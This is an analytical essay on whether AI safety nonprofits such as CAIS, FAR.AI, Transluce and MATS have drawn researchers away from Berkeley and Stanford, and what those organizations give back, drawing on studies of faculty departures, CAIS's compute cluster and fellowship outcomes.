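
US science funding has become less reliable since the main organizations began. The L.A. Times' *Nobel Prize winner leaving UC Berkeley for new role in China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration cut science funding, suspended research grants and tightened immigration rules. The prizewinner, chemist Omar Yaghi, is leaving to lead an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Earlier in 2026, he said that grant cuts had made the state of American science "not so encouraging".

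Yaghi doesn't work on AI safety, and he is moving to another university. His departure shows that Berkeley can lose a leading scientist for reasons unrelated to safety nonprofits. The cuts can't explain why those nonprofits exist, since all of them began before the second Trump administration took office in January 2025.

The cuts could still affect people who are choosing jobs now. In March 2025, Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun and Daniela Scur surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedical labs. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the three asked each person how likely they were to stay in academia, and how likely they would have been six months earlier. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur found a striking change in sentiment.

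That is weak evidence about AI safety. Biomedical labs depend heavily on federal grants, while philanthropists have paid for much of the safety research at universities. The participants also had to recall how they felt before the disruption, and later events may have distorted their memories. A comparable survey of machine learning doctoral students would be more useful.

Changes in admissions could affect universities more than the nonprofits do. In the 63 departments that CRA followed, new computer science doctoral students fell by about 250 (15%) in 2025, to 1,446. CRA does not establish the cause, but lack of interest is unlikely, since applications had risen steeply since 2022.

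Immigration rules could leave Berkeley and Stanford with fewer students, and so fewer future safety researchers, even if nonprofits hire none of them. About 64% of new computer science doctoral students across all departments in the 2025 survey were not US residents. Stanford HAI expects fewer international graduates in AI because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling.

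### Records that would settle it

A better count would need the degree, graduation date and previous job of everyone on the research teams at CAIS, FAR.AI and Transluce. MATS could add the same information about its fellows, along with whether they paused or quit a degree. The two universities would need to supply records of resignations, leave and student withdrawals, though they wouldn't have to publish names.

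The University of California publishes its employees' annual pay, so a sharp fall in a Berkeley professor's pay could be a sign of leave or part-time work, though pay can also change for other reasons. Stanford is private and has no equivalent public list of professors' salaries.

To find out which graduates would have stayed in academia, researchers would need to ask them which jobs they applied for and which offers they turned down. It would be best to ask before they join a nonprofit, because someone who is happy there may later forget how seriously they considered a professorship. A graduate who joined FAR.AI after declining an academic offer would be much stronger evidence of a loss than one who never applied for an academic job.

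## What do the departures cost the universities, and what comes back?

Few people have left Berkeley or Stanford for these organizations, but one professor teaches and advises so many students that a single departure can matter. The organizations give universities computing time, teaching material and software in return. Much of this help goes to other universities, so it doesn't fully make up for the loss to the department that someone leaves.

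### How a departure does harm

The most direct loss is advising. A professor with six doctoral students who each take six years would graduate one a year. If that professor leaves and the department takes three years to find a successor, the department will eventually produce about three fewer doctorates. If the successor doesn't work on safety, the field loses one safety graduate a year for much longer.

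Courses can disappear in the same way. A seminar on AI safety may exist only because one professor wants to teach it, whereas a department will always find someone to teach introductory machine learning.

Departures can also change what researchers study and publish. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Their safety research tends to focus on alignment and testing before release, and less on problems such as bias after release. Professors who move to a company may drop such subjects, and they usually need permission to publish. This is less of a concern with CAIS, FAR.AI and Transluce, which publish much of their work, although FAR.AI keeps some of its tests for developers confidential.

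Finally, a student may leave before finishing. One who never returns loses the degree, and the adviser loses someone who had just become useful.

### Professors who left for industry

The best evidence on what students lose comes from the AI field as a whole. Gofman and Jin (2022) asked whether students founded fewer AI start-ups after AI professors at their university moved to industry. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* appeared in The Journal of Finance in February 2024.

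Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities and found 4,086 with tenured or tenure-track posts. Between 2004 and 2018, 211 of them took a job at a company or founded one. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Carnegie Mellon lost the most, with 16, while Berkeley lost 11 and Stanford eight.

They then identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI start-ups. To relate the two, they estimated

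ln(1 + N) = α + θ + βD + φR + ε

for each university and graduation year. N is the number of that year's graduates who later founded an AI start-up, D is the average share of the university's AI professors who left each year over the previous six years, and R is the rank of its computer science department. The term α absorbs changes that affected every university in the same year, and θ absorbs lasting differences, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley. The last term, ε, is whatever the equation can't explain. A negative β means that a university produced fewer founders than usual after more of its professors had left.

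For tenured professors, β was about −2.6, so an increase of one standard deviation in D, which is 0.02, went with a drop of about 5% in one plus the number of founders. At the average of 0.67 founders a year, that is roughly one fewer founder every 12 years. A university with seven AI professors, the average in the sample, would reach a D of 0.02 by losing a little under one of them over six years.

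The estimated effect on funding was larger. When departures of tenured faculty four to six years before graduation rose by one standard deviation, graduates' AI start-ups each raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less in their early rounds.

The timing supports Gofman and Jin's explanation that students missed the chance to learn from the professor. The effect on the number of founders came mainly from departures four to six years before graduation, when most of the students had not yet arrived. Students who overlapped with the professor had at least learned something. The effect was also stronger for professors of deep learning, then a new field that was hard to learn elsewhere, and at universities with a top-ten computer science department. It was significant for master's and doctoral students but not for undergraduates. The result for undergraduates is less certain because an earlier draft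 found harm at every degree level, according to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*.

Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations:

- A general decline at the university or in its city should also have reduced other software and internet start-ups, but they found no such effect. Besides, 87% of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city.
- The best students might have gone elsewhere. But universities that lost AI professors did not enroll noticeably fewer of the 424 doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships.
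- Professors might have hired their best students, who then had no reason to found a company. That should show up most clearly soon after a departure, and the effect was weaker then.

These checks are good but not conclusive, because the departures were not randomly assigned. A department that was falling behind in AI specifically could have lost both its professors and its would-be founders. LinkedIn also misses people, and Gofman and Jin estimate that their search covered about 71% of AI professors at four universities they examined closely. Two of the manuscript's counts are also hard to reconcile. It reports that only 18% of the founders came from universities with a top-ten department, but it credits Stanford alone with 125 founders, which would be 25% of the sample. The finding about top universities depends on which universities were classified as having a top-ten department.

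### Does this apply to safety nonprofits?

The study measured start-ups, which are a poor proxy for safety research. It counts a graduate who takes a research job instead of founding a company as a loss, even though that choice may benefit AI safety.

Gofman and Jin found harm when tenured professors left but no significant effect when untenured professors did, and most of the people these nonprofits may have taken from academia were new graduates. Jacob Steinhardt is tenured, but he kept his Berkeley post when he founded Transluce. Of the 211 professors in the study, 70 also kept a university post, and Gofman and Jin counted them together with the 141 who left completely, so the study can't show how much difference keeping a post makes.

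Even if Steinhardt counted as a full departure, the predicted effect would be small. At a university with 40 AI professors, one departure adds 1/240, or about 0.004, to the six-year average. Multiplying that by 2.6 gives a predicted drop of about 1%, though perhaps more at a top department.

Students can still learn from the work nonprofits publish, but if Gofman and Jin are right about the cause, a paper or a program can't fully replace an adviser on campus. Students in the study could already use free AI software, online courses and published papers, and the departures still seemed to hurt.

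### Newer studies of academic careers

More recent work indicates that academic AI was expanding while people left, which makes it harder to describe the departures as a simple drain. *Position* (2025), a paper about the strain on AI conferences, uses publication records to estimate that the number of AI faculty nearly doubled in a decade. Some of that growth may come from professors in other areas who began publishing on AI, which would add AI researchers without adding university posts.

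*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) is more pessimistic. It cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhD graduates go directly into industry, close to the 65% in the Computing Research Association's 2024 figures. It also describes company research as concentrated on a limited set of tasks and methods.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) follows 11,535 professors across all fields who moved between American universities from 2011 to 2020 and compares them with more than 200,000 who stayed. Movers found new co-authors but did not generally become more productive. Prestigious universities gained more professors than they lost, and less prestigious ones lost more than they gained. Berkeley and Stanford can therefore probably replace someone who leaves by hiring from a less prestigious university, which then has a vacancy to fill.

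### Computing time from CAIS

The largest measurable return is a computing cluster that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lets safety researchers use for free, with staff to help them. It has 256 A100s, chips used to train AI models, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. The cluster for researchers affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has 40 H100s, a newer and faster chip, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. Even if each H100 did the work of three A100s, CAIS's cluster would be about twice as powerful, though Stanford has other computers too.

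If renting an A100 costs $1.50 an hour, a year's use of all 256 in CAIS's cluster is worth about $3.4 million. Split evenly among the roughly 20 labs CAIS says it supports, that would be about $170,000 each. The real figure is lower because CAIS's own researchers also use the cluster.

By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). CAIS's partial list of users includes 16 professors, from universities as far apart as Tübingen and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Two are at Berkeley and two are at Stanford.

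One of the papers, a broad test of how far people can trust GPT models, won an award at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote it using computing time from CAIS, helped found Virtue AI the next year.

Universities gained less than the number of papers on CAIS's list suggests. Dan Hendrycks is an author of several of the papers, and some university labs would have found other computers to use. But a small lab with little grant money may have had no realistic alternative.

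Access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster has become harder to get. The form for *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* was closed in April 2025, with a note that limited capacity had already led CAIS to favor professors. By September, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they had a safety grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The cluster was still running in 2026. In July, CAIS's *Getting Started* told new users to have the head of their lab contact an administrator, and in November CAIS's home page still featured the cluster.

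CAIS staff must also approve each new project on the cluster, and their *New Project Approval Form* excludes work that makes models more capable in general, even if they become safer as a result. The exclusion fits the argument of *Safetywashing*, but the approval requirement gives an outside charity a say in which projects a university lab can afford to run.

### Courses, workshops and software

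The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, in December 2024. It is for readers without a machine-learning background, so a professor in another department could build a course around it. CAIS's online course based on the book had 240 participants in 2024, and CAIS now advertises it as training more than 1,000 people. There is also an introductory course on Coursera.

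Those numbers are large for a university course. But a student in a class such as Stanford's "Preventing Human Extinction" could get to know the professors and ask them for a summer project and, later, a letter of recommendation, a chance few people on an online course get.

CAIS has also tried to draw in established academics. In 2024 it offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, and 120 researchers registered. A workshop it ran at NeurIPS that year received 51 papers and accepted 34. Another workshop, on controlling and securing AI chips, had 20 participants, 14 of them professors who specialize in hardware security. It probably gave these professors an easy way to try a new subject without leaving their jobs.

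FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops have a similar purpose. In January 2026 it planned to hold three a year instead of two, with some in new regions, including Asia. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, doesn't mention grants to university researchers, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, will reach professors' labs.

Transluce mainly contributes software. It says that labs at Princeton and the University of Illinois use Docent, its program for analyzing what AI agents did. It doesn't list Berkeley or Stanford as users, or say how many students use the program or what they have found with it. Software can still be a substantial benefit, since another lab can adopt it at little extra cost to Transluce.

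### Fellows who start doctorates

People also move from these organizations into universities. MATS followed up with a group of 36 fellows about five months after their four-month extension ended in July 2024. It reported that 22% of the 18 who took part, or about four people, were pursuing a doctorate. The share of all 36 could be anywhere from 11% to 61%, depending on how many of the other 18 were doing so.

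Some of the four may not be new to academia. MATS describes two fellows who had wanted an academic career as "entering or continuing" a doctorate, so at least one could have been a student all along. MATS doesn't name the universities, and nearly half of the group had worked from London, so some of the doctorates may be in Britain.

Still, the results don't suggest that MATS was moving large numbers of people from universities to AI companies. Many of the fellows wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. About six of the 18 were doing independent research and three had no job. A doctorate would have given some of them several years of income and supervision.

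### Who gains and who loses?

Doctoral students have the most to gain and lose. A student whose adviser stays can use CAIS's cluster or Docent and perhaps find a job at FAR.AI afterwards. If the adviser leaves or splits the week between two jobs, the student may wait longer for help with the most important decisions, such as when to abandon a failing project. Most doctoral students at Berkeley and Stanford probably gain more than they lose, because so few advisers have left. The outcome is harder to judge for Steinhardt's students, who get less of his time but may get better access to Transluce's people and tools.

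Undergraduates have less to gain or lose. They rarely need 256 processors, and they can read CAIS's textbook wherever they study. They mainly risk losing a course, or a professor who would have given them a first research project.

Universities may be missing roughly 5 to 14 papers a year because of the departures. This estimate assumes that one to three of the graduates who joined these nonprofits would otherwise have taken academic jobs. *Position* reports that AI faculty now publish more than 4.5 papers a year on average. A quarter of the professors on CAIS's list are at Berkeley or Stanford. If they accounted for a quarter of the 77 papers the cluster supported in 2024, they wrote about 19. The cluster would make up for the loss if between a quarter and three-quarters of those papers would not have been written without it.

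Even this comparison overstates Berkeley and Stanford's losses, since most of the missing academics would have worked at other universities. It also counts all papers equally. Some work has moved elsewhere. When Hendrycks publishes from CAIS, Berkeley no longer gets the credit, but anyone can still read the paper.

The safety field can gain even when a department loses a researcher. Hendrycks and Adam Gleave still work on safety, with more engineers than a new assistant professor could hire. But the field may lose their teaching. Employers told MATS that they were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Doctoral programs are one of the few places that spend years preparing people for that, and even an extended MATS fellowship is much shorter.

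### Two ways to read the evidence

The drain may be serious even if only a handful of graduates have left, because safety is a small field and those who can raise millions of dollars for a new organization are probably among the most able. A professor who graduates one doctoral student a year for 30 years trains 30 researchers, some of whom become advisers themselves. Gofman and Jin's results also suggest that the harm takes years to appear. Transluce started only in 2024, so it is too early to conclude that nothing has gone wrong.

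When a graduate doesn't apply for a faculty post, the university hires someone else. Its loss is the difference between what the two would have contributed, which may be large if the person hired doesn't work on safety and small if they do. If the founders hadn't started these organizations, they might have left for companies anyway, and the universities would probably have gotten less back. On present evidence, a drain is plausible for a few specialized research groups but not for either university as a whole.

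The opposite view is that these organizations have added something universities could not have built. Few departments would buy 256 processors and lend them to rival institutions, or pay experienced engineers to spend months on someone else's experiment. CAIS's cluster serves about 20 labs, so CAIS can help more doctoral students than Hendrycks could have advised as a professor. BERI provides help without asking anyone to leave their university.

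How much of this is additional depends on what the donors would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy supported university groups as well as nonprofits, so some of the money might have paid for academic posts, students or computers. If so, the nonprofits have partly replaced academic capacity rather than added to it. Universities hire more slowly, but the capacity they built might have lasted longer. A tenured professor can teach for decades, whereas CAIS had closed its cluster to most new applicants by 2025.
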